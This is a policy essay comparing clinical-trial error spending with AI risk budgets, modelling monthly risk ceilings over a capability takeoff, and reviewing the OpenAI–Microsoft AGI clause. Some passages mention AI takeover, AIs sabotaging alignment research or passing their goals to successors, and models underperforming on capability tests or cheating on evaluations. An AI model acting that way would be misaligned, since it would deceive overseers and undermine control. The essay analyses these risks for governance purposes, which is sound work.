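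The first safeguard is to choose the function before anyone monitors the data. FDA's *Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials of Drugs and Biologics* (2019) also asks sponsors to set a target number of looks, an approximate schedule and rules for changing it. These rules should depend only on facts statistically independent of the drug's estimated effect, such as the enrolment rate. A sponsor may plan extra looks in case enrolment is slow, but it should not bring a look forward because the last result was promising.

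The second safeguard is to keep interim results away from people who could act on them. The E20 draft strongly recommends that only an independent monitoring committee and a separate group of statisticians see interim results that compare the treatments. The committee tells the sponsor whether to continue, usually without disclosing the results. A change of plan can still reveal information, because someone who knows the rule for enlarging a trial can infer the estimated effect from the new size.

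FDA also restricts changes to the endpoint, the outcome by which researchers judge the drug. A sponsor unsure which outcome to use may choose between candidates partway through the trial, but it must specify the rule for choosing in advance and use a statistical test that accounts for the choice. Otherwise, it could wait to see where its drug did best and make that outcome the endpoint. FDA recommends discussing such designs with its reviewers early, because the choice also involves clinical judgement.

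Some trials have a binding futility rule, which requires them to stop if the drug looks unlikely to succeed. In return, they can use a more lenient threshold for success. If the sponsor continues such a trial after it meets the futility criteria, FDA will probably treat it as having failed to show that the drug works, regardless of the final data.

The 2019 guidance is final but does not bind sponsors, and FDA still listed E20 as a draft in May 2026. But sponsors have a strong reason to follow FDA's advice, because they need its approval to sell their drugs.

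Rule-makers could apply much of this to AI. They could fix the spending schedule and the definition of the milestone before work began, and allow changes to review dates only for reasons unrelated to test results. Keeping results from the developer would be much harder, because a developer needs to know how its models behave if it is to improve them. An independent body could still keep some tests from the developer and decide alone whether the developer had reached the milestone.

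### Where the comparison fails

If later trials show that an approved drug does not work, a regulator can withdraw it, although some patients will have been harmed by then. Medicine can tolerate a steady number of these false positives because regulators can correct them. If researchers tested 1,000 ineffective drugs at the 5% level, about 50 would pass. This reasoning does not apply to an irreversible AI catastrophe, so the 5% convention in medicine does not justify a 5% AI risk budget.

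The two percentages also measure different things. The 5% in a trial is the chance of a positive result if the drug is ineffective, which statisticians can calculate because patients are assigned at random. An AI risk budget caps the chance that a catastrophe actually happens, and assessors have no comparable way to calculate that.

Researchers use their error allowance only when they test the data, so a trial that runs two years late uses none of it during the delay. An AI developer's existing models, however, keep using up its risk budget. If progress towards the milestone stalled, a spending function based on progress would allow no further risk, and the developer could comply only by bringing the hazard to zero.

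DeMets and Lan explain that if a result crosses the threshold but the monitoring committee decides to continue the trial, statisticians can treat the error allowance from the earlier looks as unspent and use it later. This is legitimate because a false positive requires somebody to declare success, and the committee has not done so. An AI developer cannot recover part of its risk budget this way, because the risk it has taken counts regardless of what anyone declares.

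The most serious practical difficulty is measuring progress. Clinical researchers can count deaths, but alignment research has no agreed unit of progress. A developer could count passed tests, solved subproblems or published results, and each might give a different value of t. Progress would be easier to measure for a milestone such as a score on a fixed capability test, but reaching half the required score may not mean that half the work is done.

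Calculating a fraction also requires an estimate of the total. Researchers estimate the number of events they need when they design a trial, using the smallest effect they want to detect and the error rates they will accept. Nobody can make a similar calculation for alignment, because nobody knows how much work a solution requires. Suppose a developer with a 5% budget and even spending believes it is 60% of the way to a solution and has incurred 3% risk. If the task turns out to be twice as large, the developer is only 30% of the way there and should have incurred only 1.5% risk. It has about 2% left for the remaining 70% of the enlarged task, so to stay within budget it must cut its risk per unit of work to less than a third of the original rate.

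## A monthly risk ceiling over a period that ends at a capability level

Capability is easier to measure than progress in alignment research. The most detailed proposal for capping AI risk, in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026), uses two capability levels to mark out a dangerous period. The paper describes four ways the US government could slow development of the most capable models. The group spent about a week on the proposals and calls them tentative.

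The simplest option is a temporary pause. The government could enforce it by requiring companies to spend all their compute (the chips and data centres that AI runs on) on serving existing models to customers. Under the second option, companies would have to spend at least 70% of their compute on outside customers and 25% on safety research that they publish, which would leave little for making models more capable. The third option would bar companies from using a model for AI research until about nine months after it finished training.

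The group regards these three as imperfect substitutes for limiting risk directly. It would prefer a cap on risk, such as less than 1% existential risk per company per month, though it thinks this would be difficult to run well. Outside assessors would get the same access to a company as its employees. Each would estimate the risk from the company's work over a specific future period, and the government would compare a weighted average of the estimates with the cap. A company could then advance quickly when it had strong evidence of safety, and it would have a reason to withdraw a model it caught trying to pass its own goals on to its successor.

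The group expects companies to press the assessors for low estimates, and it thinks it would be difficult to build an institution that can resist this pressure. It also warns that such assessments may reward companies for keeping near-term risk low without rewarding long-term alignment research. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's post added that METR's employee-level access to Anthropic is voluntary. A company could withdraw such access as soon as an audit threatened to delay its training.

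### What 1% a month adds up to

Like an annual tolerance, a monthly ceiling does not fix the total risk. A ceiling of 1% a month permits one company a 16.5% risk of catastrophe over 18 months (1 − 0.99^18). Three companies at the same rate would together create a 42% risk over 18 months and a 60% risk over 30.

The AI Futures Project illustrates its cap with a takeoff period that lasts 18 months at full speed and carries a 75% chance of irreversible AI takeover. In this example, the cap reduces the chance to around 40% while the US stays ahead of China. The group equates this to roughly 1% per company per month for three companies, which is correct if the takeoff still lasts about 17 months. But the cap would slow companies down, and the group thinks the US could delay by about a year before China caught up. If that delay stretched the takeoff to 30 months, a 40% total would allow each company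 only 0.57% a month.

The takeoff could also last much longer. According to Gan, the group's published forecasts for this stretch have medians of 9 to 18 months and 90th percentiles of 3.6 to 15.5 years. The table shows the total risk that a ceiling of 1% per company per month would permit.

| Length of takeoff | One company | Three companies |
|---|---|---|
| 9 months | 9% | 24% |
| 18 months | 16.5% | 42% |
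| 30 months | 26% | 60% |
| 3.6 years | 35% | 73% |
| 15.5 years | 85% | 99.6% |

These are upper limits, and the systems in a fifteen-year takeoff might well be less dangerous in any month. Still, a government that adopted this ceiling would not know whether it was accepting a 24% risk of catastrophe or a near-certain one. The actual ceiling would probably be higher than 1% a month, because the group expects the early months to carry less risk than the later ones.

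The proposal doesn't specify when the cap would end, but the group says that the government could relax it if China accelerated, and that the US could speed up again if Chinese dominance became imminent. The period could therefore end, in effect, because of an event that gives no evidence about whether AI has become safer.

### Gan's model of a ceiling with a deadline

Gan turns this example into a model in which the dangerous period has a definite end. Capability is an index that starts at 0 with the Automated Coder and reaches 1 with AI that dominates top human experts. At full speed, a lab devotes 50% of its compute to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers. Compute doubles every six months, and better models speed up the research that produces their successors. As a result, capability rises slowly for a year and then goes from 0.5 to 1 in the last three months,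 which also account for three-quarters of the danger.

Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge, S, which reduces the hazard from every later model. The hazard at any moment is

λ = (h + k × v) × e^(−S)

where h is the state hazard per month of operating a model at the current capability, k is the step hazard per unit of capability gained, and v is the capability gained per month. Each time S rises by about 0.69, both kinds of hazard halve.

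The regulator promises to keep the combined hazard from three companies at or below 0.0492 a month, or about 1.6% per company. It also promises that no capability level will arrive more than 12 months later than it would have at full speed. This deadline applies at every level because a rival could overtake a lab that fell too far behind early on, even if the lab later caught up. The regulator has to make both promises before it knows how much protection a given amount of safety research effort produces.

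Whether it can keep them depends mainly on the last and most dangerous model. Without any safety knowledge, that model's state hazard would be 2.82 a month, about 57 times the ceiling. The lab must therefore cut the hazard 57-fold, which requires S to reach the natural logarithm of 57, about 4.05.

At its usual 5% share of compute, safety research adds about 0.086 to S each month. Giving it all the compute, 20 times as much, makes S grow only 2.74 times as fast, by about 0.236 a month, because of diminishing returns. Dividing 4.05 by 0.236 gives a minimum of 17.2 months.

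The deadline allows 30 months, 18 for the full-speed takeoff and 12 for the delay. If safety research were less than 0.57 times as productive as assumed (17.2 divided by 30), the lab could not gain enough knowledge in time, and no rule would let it keep both promises. The real threshold is higher, because a lab that spent everything on safety for 30 months would never develop the final model.

### Learning first, then developing

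Gan then looks for a plan that keeps both promises. Under "learn-then-replay", the lab puts all its compute into safety research for the first 12 months, while capability stays at the level of the Automated Coder. By the end of that year its compute has quadrupled, so one-eighth of it can support as much capability research as half did before. The lab then follows its original development path exactly a year late and puts the other seven-eighths into safety.

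Learn-then-replay works if safety research is at least 0.69 times as productive as assumed. Between 0.57 and 0.69, nobody has shown whether any plan would work. At 0.69, learn-then-replay leaves an 8% risk of catastrophe, compared with 75% at full speed. This comparison slightly understates the benefit, because the 75% is for safety research at its full assumed productivity, where learn-then-replay would leave a 2% risk.

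Under this plan, customers get nothing for 30 months. They lose all the value of the services they would have received over the first two years, and 13% of the value over five years. If the regulator can rule out productivity lower than assumed, a plan that loses less value is enough. The lab then learns for 7.5 months and keeps serving customers while it develops. Customers lose 4.1% of the five-year value, and an 8% risk remains.

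Gan takes the 18 months, the 75%, the 40% and the 12 months from the AI Futures example, which that group offered only as an illustration, and adds further assumptions about how research responds to compute, so none of these numbers is an estimate of the actual danger. Nobody has measured how much safety research reduces hazard. Other forecasts of catastrophe are much lower, including medians of 5% to 10% in surveys of AI researchers. The thresholds of 0.57 and 0.69 depend on the ratio between the full-speed risk and the ceiling, so they stay the same if the risk is lower and the regulator tightens the ceiling in proportion. With a 36-month takeoff they fall to 0.50 and 0.59, but learn-then-replay then gives up 43% of five-year services.

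### How a lab can obey the ceiling and still add to the risk

Learn-then-replay keeps the total risk far below what the ceiling allows. A lab that ran at 0.0492 a month for the full 30 months would obey both rules and incur a 77% risk. Gan also simulates a lab that slows down only when it reaches the ceiling and moves the spare research compute into safety. At the assumed productivity, that lab's risk is 64.5%.

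If safety research is half as productive, the same lab finishes 25 months late and its total risk is about 82%, compared with 75% at full speed. If it is a quarter as productive, the lab finishes 52 months late and its total risk is 95%. The lab stays under the monthly ceiling throughout, but the delay adds so many months of risk that the total goes up.

These figures assume that the full-speed risk is 75% regardless of how productive safety research is. If the danger of each model is fixed instead, less productive safety research also raises the full-speed risk. At half the productivity, the full-speed risk is 93.5%, and the ceiling lowers it to 88%. The ceiling may therefore help or harm overall, and the regulator doesn't know enough about the danger to tell which.

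A budget for the whole takeoff would limit total risk directly. A 5% budget would last only about a month if risk ran at the monthly ceiling. Learn-then-replay would stay within that budget at the assumed productivity, with a 2% risk, but would exceed it at a productivity of 0.69.

### Does the danger end at expert-level AI?

All these totals stop when the takeoff ends, because Gan assumes that the danger ends then too. Gan's reason is that an expert-level AI that people still control could help them align its successors. The AI Futures Project, which Gan cites for this, argues only that time late in the takeoff is especially valuable because smarter AIs can help with alignment and governance. It doesn't say that the danger is over once those AIs arrive.

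The argument has some merit, because an AI that outperforms top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks should also outperform them at alignment research. But such an AI helps only if people still control it, and a capability test cannot establish that. The same group worries that AIs could sabotage the research they are used for and align the next model to themselves, which a more capable AI would presumably do better. If the end of the danger depends on control, the milestone has to include evidence of control as well as capability.

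Gan also tests two versions in which state hazard continues after the takeoff and shrinks as safety research goes on. In the first, a quarter of a full-speed lab's cumulative hazard comes after the takeoff. In the second, the final model's state hazard carries over in full, and about 83% of the cumulative hazard comes afterwards. A full-speed lab in this second version has a 75% chance of causing a catastrophe overall, but a budget that ended at the milestone would cover only the roughly 21% chance that it happens before then.

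Continuing danger also changes which rules work best. The table shows how much three of them reduce total risk when each delays development by up to a year.

| Rule | Danger ends with takeoff | A quarter of hazard comes later | State hazard carries over in full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow down at the ceiling | 10.5 points | 19.8 points | 52.3 points |
| Use only older models for AI research | 6.8 points | 12.4 points | 29.8 points |
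| Pause and move research compute to safety | 54.8 points | 54.3 points | 55.5 points |

The first two rules cause most of their delay late in the takeoff. The safety knowledge gained in those extra months reduces the hazard for as long as the danger continues, so it helps little if the danger ends soon afterwards. Gan sets the full-speed risk at 75% in every version, so these results do not mean that continuing danger makes the world safer.

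Learn-then-replay looks worse if the original scenario continues past the milestone. At a productivity of 0.69, the lab's hazard reaches the ceiling just as the final model arrives, and half of it, about 0.025 a month, is state hazard. If this state hazard continues after the milestone and safety research reduces it by about 6% a month, it adds 0.41 to the cumulative hazard and raises the total risk from 8% to 39%. This assumes that the lab stops at expert-level AI. Each stronger system it trains would add step hazard.

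### When speeding up saves risk

A capability milestone creates an unusual incentive, because the work that uses up the risk budget also brings the end of the budget period nearer. Speeding up can therefore reduce the total risk over the period, whereas with a calendar date, a developer that speeds up fits more dangerous work into the same time.

Moving faster reduces state hazard but not step hazard. Leaving safety research aside, suppose that at a developer's planned speed the takeoff carries a state hazard of 0.03 and a step hazard of 0.03. The total risk is then 5.8%, which exceeds a 5% budget. If the developer doubles its speed, the state hazard falls to 0.015 and the risk to 4.4%, so it could comply by accelerating. If it halves its speed, the risk rises to 8.6%.

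Safety research can reverse this, because a slower developer learns more before it builds its most dangerous models. Gan calculates the benefit of a month's pause by multiplying the safety knowledge gained in that month by the hazard still ahead, then subtracting the state hazard incurred while waiting. At the start of the scenario, a month's pause reduces cumulative hazard by 0.117. The reduction falls to zero by month 15.9, because by then the current model is dangerous to keep running and little hazard remains before the end.

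From that point on, a developer that wanted the lowest measured risk would continue to the milestone without pausing. This is the most dangerous stretch of the takeoff, and at full speed the hazard eventually reaches 1.20 a month, a rate at which a single month carries a 70% risk. Going fast gives a lower measured risk partly because risk after the milestone isn't counted. If the danger continues past the milestone, there is much more hazard ahead and a late pause is worth more.

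The AI Futures Project reaches a different conclusion. It prioritizes slowing down late, when going too fast is riskiest and AIs are most useful for safety work. In Gan's scenario, a later pause can be clearly better even if the danger ends with the takeoff, but only if stronger models make safety research more productive and early knowledge loses value. For example, if productivity triples over the takeoff and half the knowledge fades, the best time to start a year-long pause is month 9.2, which leaves a 27% risk, compared with 30% for an immediate pause.

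If safety research achieves nothing, slowing down can prolong the danger. In that case, compute limits that stretch the takeoff by a year raise the risk by 5.4 points. A 12-month pause at the start still lowers the risk by 4.7 points, because compute keeps growing during the pause and the lab then passes through the dangerous levels faster. This benefit would shrink or disappear if rapid catch-up were more dangerous than the model assumes.

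The milestone also affects what developers want tests to show. The AI Futures Project expects that companies might make their models underperform on capability tests if high scores brought tighter limits. If reaching a capability level lifted the limits, companies would instead gain from claiming early that they had reached it.

### The case for an extra year or two

Some AI company leaders also want more time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), calls on developers in *We Must Pace the Frontier* to slow capability gains so that risk prevention can keep up. He believes current models already offer much insight into how to build AI well. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* (2026) quotes his view that "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used it to advance alignment.

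He proposes that outside evaluators work inside AI companies with employee-like access, and that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. He also wants democratic governments to seek worldwide coordination. He does not want to halt training.

Amodei's extra time is a length of delay, so its end date would depend on when the critical capabilities would otherwise have arrived. It resembles Gan's deadline, but that deadline is the longest delay a country can tolerate, while Amodei is asking for a delay long enough to be useful. Its usefulness would depend on how productive safety research is. In Gan's scenario, a year's pause that moves research compute into safety cuts the risk from 75% to about 20%. If safety research is a quarter as productive, the same kind of pause cuts the risk only to about 54%.

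This isn't independent evidence for Amodei's claim, because Gan chose the productivity so that a 12-month pause with the usual amount of safety research would cut the risk from 75% to 40%. That choice already assumes that a year helps a great deal.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, does not expect safety research to produce a high-confidence solution for superintelligent AI within a year or two, even if AI accelerates the research. He argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the US lead over China, and would therefore probably require international coordination. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible to buy time for negotiations. If he is right, the danger is unlikely to end soon after expert-level AI arrives.

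The disagreement is partly about how much developers can change the hazard. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) argues that the probability of disaster from building AI depends heavily on developers' and societies' choices, rather than being fixed. That is a reason to reassess the hazard as practices change, but assessors would still need evidence that better practices had reduced it. Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) lists among Amodei's principles a speed limit intended to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors.

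### A speed limit that changes with the evidence

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) analyses speed limits for dangerous technologies in general. In its model, a company chooses how far to scale up a technology that may prove beneficial or harmful, and it cannot scale back down. People learn about the technology both by scaling it up and by waiting. Scaling risks committing everyone to a harmful technology, while waiting delays any benefits. The company may know more than the regulator, and it may bear less of the harm or capture more of the gains than society does.

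The regulator works out how far it would scale the technology in each period if it were in charge, given what it would know by then. It sets that level as the maximum, and the company can go slower. The maximum can rise quickly after good news and stay the same after bad news. An AI regulator could likewise allow a larger increase in capability after encouraging safety results.

Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that this adaptive speed limit gives society the best worst-case outcome across all the ways the company might learn and all the preferences they consider. A company that stays below the limit gives up immediate gains because it may soon learn something that makes the wait worthwhile. Society has at least as much reason to be cautious as the company, so it benefits from that restraint too.

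The limit also remains worth enforcing as time passes. If the number of technology levels is finite, it is the only rule that gives the best worst-case outcome and that a regulator would never have reason to replace partway through. A regulator may have reason to replace a risk budget with a rigid end. If new evidence of danger appears the day before the budget's limits are due to lift, the regulator will want to extend them, and developers who foresee this will not trust the end date.

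The result also holds when waiting gives people time to reduce the harm, for example through AI safety research, even if harms become harder to reduce as the technology grows. The regulator takes this second benefit of waiting into account when it sets the limit.

However, an adaptive speed limit maximises expected benefit and does not cap the total probability of catastrophe. A regulator that expected large enough benefits could therefore permit a high risk under such a limit. To set it, the regulator must know how much harm the technology could do and how likely that harm is, the estimates AI assessors find hardest to make. The model also includes only one company and no foreign rival. It runs for a fixed number of periods, so a regulator applying the limit to AI would still have to decide how far ahead to plan.

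## The AGI clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

From 2019 to 2026, some of Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology were due to end when OpenAI achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI). Anyone who ends a risk budget at a capability level has to settle what counts as reaching that level and who decides. The two companies faced the same questions, although they were not capping a risk, and they changed their answers more than once. In April 2026 they replaced the milestone with dates, and the European Union later did the same with a trigger in its AI Act.

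### A milestone that OpenAI's board could declare

In July 2019 Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion in OpenAI in return for exclusive cloud computing rights and a commercial licence. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) quotes OpenAI's announcement that it would license "some of our pre-AGI technologies". The contract later became an exhibit in Elon Musk's court case against OpenAI. It defined AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work", according to the news item *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed*.

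According to OpenAI's own explanation, quoted by VentureBeat, the six-member board of its nonprofit would decide when the company had "attained AGI" by this definition, and Microsoft's licences would not cover AGI. The commentator Siegler notes that the board was supposed to consult Microsoft, but calls the arrangement a huge conflict of interest.

OpenAI stood to gain from an early AGI declaration, which would let it keep its most valuable technology for itself, while Microsoft stood to gain from a late one. Fortune (2025) describes the board's power as possible leverage for ending or changing Microsoft's rights, and says Microsoft reportedly feared a premature declaration. Windows Central points out that Microsoft could have sued for bad faith but might then have been stuck in court.

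OpenAI also had reasons to hold back, because it depended on Microsoft's consent and on its money, which eventually came to more than $13 billion. According to an internal OpenAI memo from June 2019, which GeekWire found in court documents, Microsoft's investment came with approval rights over major decisions, including changes to OpenAI's structure. Microsoft had contributed 85% of the partners' money, which gave it an effective veto.

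Musk, who is seeking up to $134 billion in damages, alleges that OpenAI and Microsoft shared a motive for secrecy. His complaint, which HackerNoon reproduces, says they stood to make a fortune selling technology that OpenAI had promised to make freely available. If he is right about the motive, both companies could gain from a late declaration of AGI, and the clause gave no outsider the power to declare it.

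The definition also left the board a lot of discretion. A Reuters column on the dispute, *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract*, asks whether anyone could measure such a standard without deploying the system in the real world, and says the economic value of many jobs is hard to define.

### A profit threshold of about $100 billion

A 2023 agreement reportedly added a profit threshold. OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems had "the ability to generate the maximum total profits" to which its earliest investors were entitled, about $100 billion. Willison quotes these terms from a December 2024 report by the news outlet The Information, which was based on documents OpenAI had given to investors.

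Accounts differ on how this threshold related to the older definition. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes it as an extra condition, so a system would have to outperform humans and also be able to earn the money. Ticong (2025), in *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance*, describes it as an alternative, so Microsoft could lose access to future models either when the board declared AGI or when the technology became profitable enough. The word "only" in The Information's report supports the first reading.

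On that reading, the threshold protected Microsoft from an early declaration of AGI. OpenAI was losing money and did not expect an annual profit until 2029, so the board would have struggled to argue that the company's systems could generate $100 billion in profits. A declaration would still have been possible, because the test depended on a forecast of the profits the systems could generate rather than on profits already earned.

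The threshold may also have been meant to ensure that investors got their return before their rights ended. Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) reports that Microsoft's planning documents from early 2023 included a target return of $92 billion. That figure is close to the threshold, but the similarity doesn't prove why the companies chose it. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, wrote in 2019 that OpenAI's profit caps were larger than 90% of public companies and therefore not very constraining. A milestone set at the maximum profit was therefore bound to be distant too.

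Profit is easier to check than a claim that a system outperforms humans, but it doesn't measure capability. A price war could keep a very capable system from earning $100 billion, and a popular product could earn that much without being AGI. A risk budget that ended at a profit threshold would have the same problem, because a system can become dangerous long before it becomes profitable.

### An independent panel, with a backstop for some rights

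By 2025 each company had something the other wanted. OpenAI wanted to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose alongside profit. Michael Wetter, a Microsoft executive, testified that Microsoft's approval rights covered this change. OpenAI's board still had the power to declare AGI. The companies signed a preliminary agreement on 11 September and announced the final one on 28 October.

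*The next chapter of the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership* (OpenAI, 2025) says that OpenAI would still declare AGI, but an independent expert panel would have to verify the declaration. Microsoft supported the restructuring and held a stake of about 27% afterward. It is reasonable to infer that Microsoft consented partly in exchange for protection from a one-sided declaration, but the companies did not give this as their reason.

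They also set different end points for different rights. The table compares these with the terms OpenAI (2026) announced six months later in *The next phase of the Microsoft OpenAI partnership*.

| Right or payment | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Through 2032, including models developed after AGI | Through 2032 |
| Exclusivity of Microsoft's rights | Until AGI | Ended |
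| Microsoft's licence to confidential research methods | Until the panel verifies AGI or through 2030, whichever comes first | Not mentioned |
| OpenAI's revenue share to Microsoft | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, up to a total cap |

Under the October 2025 terms, Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or on a backstop date, whichever came first. The revenue share would end only when the panel verified AGI, so without verification OpenAI would have kept paying indefinitely. Reuters puts the payments at about 20% of OpenAI's revenue, so verification would have saved OpenAI about $2 billion on every $10 billion it earned afterwards.

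OpenAI thus still gained from an early finding and Microsoft from a late one. Microsoft did have one small reason to favor an early finding, which is that it would apparently have lifted limits on the computing power Microsoft could use to pursue AGI itself with OpenAI's technology. These limits were far above the size of the systems used to train leading models at the time, so they probably mattered much less than the revenue share.

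The panel took the final decision away from a board with a stake in the outcome, but the companies did not make clear how the panel would decide. According to The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI*, they said they would appoint the panel but did not disclose its members, criteria or the definition of AGI it would apply. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* also found the process and the definition unclear. Siegler doubted that a panel could define AGI when the companies could not.

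The chief executives of OpenAI and Microsoft did not seem to agree on what AGI meant. Reuters reports that Microsoft's Satya Nadella dismissed claims to have reached it as "senseless benchmark hacking" and preferred to look for a world economy growing at 10% a year. OpenAI's Sam Altman said on a podcast in late 2025 that "we built AGI" and that it had not changed the world much. In August 2025, according to The Decoder, he had called AGI "not a super useful term". He and OpenAI's chief scientist also said they wanted an autonomous AI researcher by March 2028 and would define what that meant when the time came. A panel might have verified AGI at once by Altman's standard but never by Nadella's.

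Altman's remark did not end the payments. On 27 February 2026, when OpenAI announced new funding and a partnership with Amazon, OpenAI and Microsoft said in a joint statement that their deal had not changed (OpenAI, 2026). The contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining whether it had been achieved remained the same, and the companies again published neither. They also said that the revenue share had always covered income from OpenAI's partnerships with other cloud providers. The amount that depended on the panel's finding would therefore grow with that income.

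### Fixed dates in place of the milestone

On 27 April 2026 OpenAI announced that it would keep paying Microsoft the same share of its revenue until the end of 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap. Microsoft would keep a non-exclusive licence through 2032 and stop paying OpenAI a share of its own revenue.

The announcement does not mention AGI or the panel. Willison inferred from the phrase about technology progress that the clause had ended. Foley's *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again* (2026) read it the same way, and Exame's *OpenAI e Microsoft enterram contrato para AGI antes mesmo da sua criação* (2026) concluded that the panel and any duty to announce AGI were gone. All three are very probably right about the payments, but the unpublished contract could still contain some provision about AGI, for example for the research methods.

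The new terms removed the risk of a dispute over whether the revenue share had ended and gave OpenAI a definite last payment. Which company gained depends on when a panel would have verified AGI. Suppose the revenue share is worth $10 billion a year (an invented figure) and the cap is too high to matter. Under the new terms, OpenAI pays $30 billion more if the panel would have verified AGI at the end of 2027, and $50 billion less if it would have done so at the end of 2035.

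The companies gave simplicity, flexibility and greater predictability as their reasons. Altman had earlier told CNBC that OpenAI was not making new deals that stopped at AGI, because he expected AGI soon. However, Reuters cites a report by The Information that a large investment from Amazon could depend on whether OpenAI goes public or achieves AGI, so OpenAI may not have given up such milestones entirely.

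The immediate cause of the renegotiation may have had little to do with AGI. According to The Information, as cited in The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*, it started because Microsoft feared that OpenAI's plan to sell products through Amazon's cloud would breach their contract.

Analysts have offered other explanations. Wes Miller of the research firm Directions on Microsoft told Foley that the change should help distract regulators worried about Microsoft locking in customers, and that it was partly an acknowledgment that neither company clearly led the field any more. His colleague David Berry thought Microsoft was reducing its exposure to OpenAI while it worked with Anthropic. Exame connects the change to OpenAI's hopes of going public. These are plausible inferences, but none of them shows that the companies had concluded that a panel could not work.

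### When a false claim pays

The history can be put in terms of a simple calculation. Suppose a company considers claiming a milestone that it knows it has not reached. Let q be the chance that the judges accept the claim, G the company's gain if they do, and K its cost if they refuse. On average, the false claim pays when

qG > (1 − q)K

If the prize G is 10 and the penalty K is 1, a false claim with a 10% chance of acceptance is worthwhile, because the expected gain is 1 and the expected penalty is 0.9. At 5%, the expected gain falls to 0.5 and the expected penalty rises to 0.95, so the claim isn't worthwhile. The break-even chance of acceptance is K/(G + K), or about 9.1%. When the prize is ten times the penalty, the judges have to reject more than ten in every eleven false claims to make lying unprofitable.

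Under the original clause, OpenAI's board judged the company's own claim, so q, the chance that a false declaration would succeed, was high unless a court intervened. At q = 90%, deterring a false declaration would require K, the loss if it failed, to be more than nine times G, the gain if it succeeded. The profit threshold and the panel both reduced q. The April 2026 amendment instead reduced G, at least for the revenue share, because a declaration no longer affected what OpenAI owed.

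G also depends on how long the company would otherwise have to wait. If OpenAI had expected to reach AGI within a year, a false claim would have saved it only a year of payments. Similarly, a developer whose risk budget ends with a verified alignment result would gain most from a false claim when alignment is hard and a true result is decades away, which is also when a false claim is most dangerous.

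Repeated claims make deterrence harder. If a company gains 10 from success and loses 1 with every rejection, repeating a claim with a 5% chance doesn't make it worthwhile. But much of the loss may be embarrassment, which a company suffers mainly the first time. Suppose the company makes up to two attempts, the decisions are independent, and only the first rejection does any harm. It then has a 9.75% chance of success and an expected gain of 0.975, slightly more than the expected loss of 0.95. Clinical researchers face a similar problem when they test their data repeatedly. A limit on the number of claims, or a rising charge for each one, would help.

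The inequality leaves out harm to everyone else. Suppose an accepted false claim would cause outsiders a loss of 1,000. At q = 10%, the company's expected net gain is 0.1, while outsiders' expected loss is 100. A law could make the company pay if an accepted claim later turned out to be false. In this example, a penalty of more than 1 would deter the company from making the claim, provided that someone was certain to discover the falsehood and collect the money.

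It also leaves out honest mistakes. A developer that mistakenly believes it has solved alignment will apply even if false claims are unprofitable, and judges who accept 5% of unsound claims will sometimes accept its claim. Rule-makers therefore have to make false claims unprofitable and also choose an acceptable error rate based on how much harm an error would do.

### One model, several measurements

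Honest, expert judges can still reach different findings because they measure differently. In a hypothetical case, a model scores 60% on a capability test with a standard harness, the software that connects a model to a test. On the same day, the same model scores 95% with a harness that helps it keep track of its earlier work.

If a contract defined AGI as a score of 90% without naming a harness, OpenAI could cite the second result and Microsoft the first, and neither would be misreporting the test. The standard harness is sensible for ranking models, but someone worried about what a model could do in practice might care more about the higher score.

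How an evaluator treats cheating can matter just as much. Suppose a milestone requires a model to succeed half the time on tasks that would take a skilled person 40 hours. An evaluator might find that the model manages 10-hour tasks if attempts in which it cheated count as failures, 50-hour tasks if they are excluded, and 200-hour tasks if they count as successes (these figures are also invented). The model would reach the milestone under the second and third scoring methods but not the first.

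A rule can reduce such disputes by fixing the test, the harness and the treatment of cheating in advance. Reuters describes a similar shift in catastrophe bonds, which pass disaster risk from insurers to investors. After a 2008 hurricane, a reinsurer and its bondholders fought for five years over what their agreement covered. Later bonds came to rely on triggers that were easier to observe, such as the wind speed at a particular place. Buyers of biotech companies similarly promise extra payments if the FDA approves a drug by a certain date, which combines an outside body's decision with a backstop date.

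A precise milestone can miss the event it is meant to detect, just as a storm can destroy a city without reaching the specified wind speed at the specified place. An AI developer can also train its models for a test once it knows exactly what the test is. Where several measurements are defensible, a rule that tightens the limits on a developer at a certain capability level should use the highest credible score, because a weak test set-up can make a dangerous model look safe. A rule that lifts the limits after good results on a safety test should use the lowest credible score.

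### From a contract to a risk budget

Under the October 2025 process, the company that wanted the finding had to ask for it, and somebody else had to confirm it. This is worth copying in a risk budget that ends with a verified alignment result. It would be stricter than current practice, in which AI companies largely judge their own safety thresholds. The developer would have to present the evidence, and the judges would need published criteria and no financial tie to the outcome.

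The same process would fail if reaching the milestone tightened the limits on a developer. Only OpenAI could start the verification of AGI, which was tolerable because OpenAI stood to gain money by starting it. A developer that had to halt at a certain capability level would gain from not reporting that it had reached that level, so an outside body would need the power to test the developer's models and decide the question without waiting for the developer to apply.

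The companies set different rights to expire at different times, and rule-makers could also do this with a risk budget. The budget could, for example, stop applying to the training of new models while still covering existing ones.

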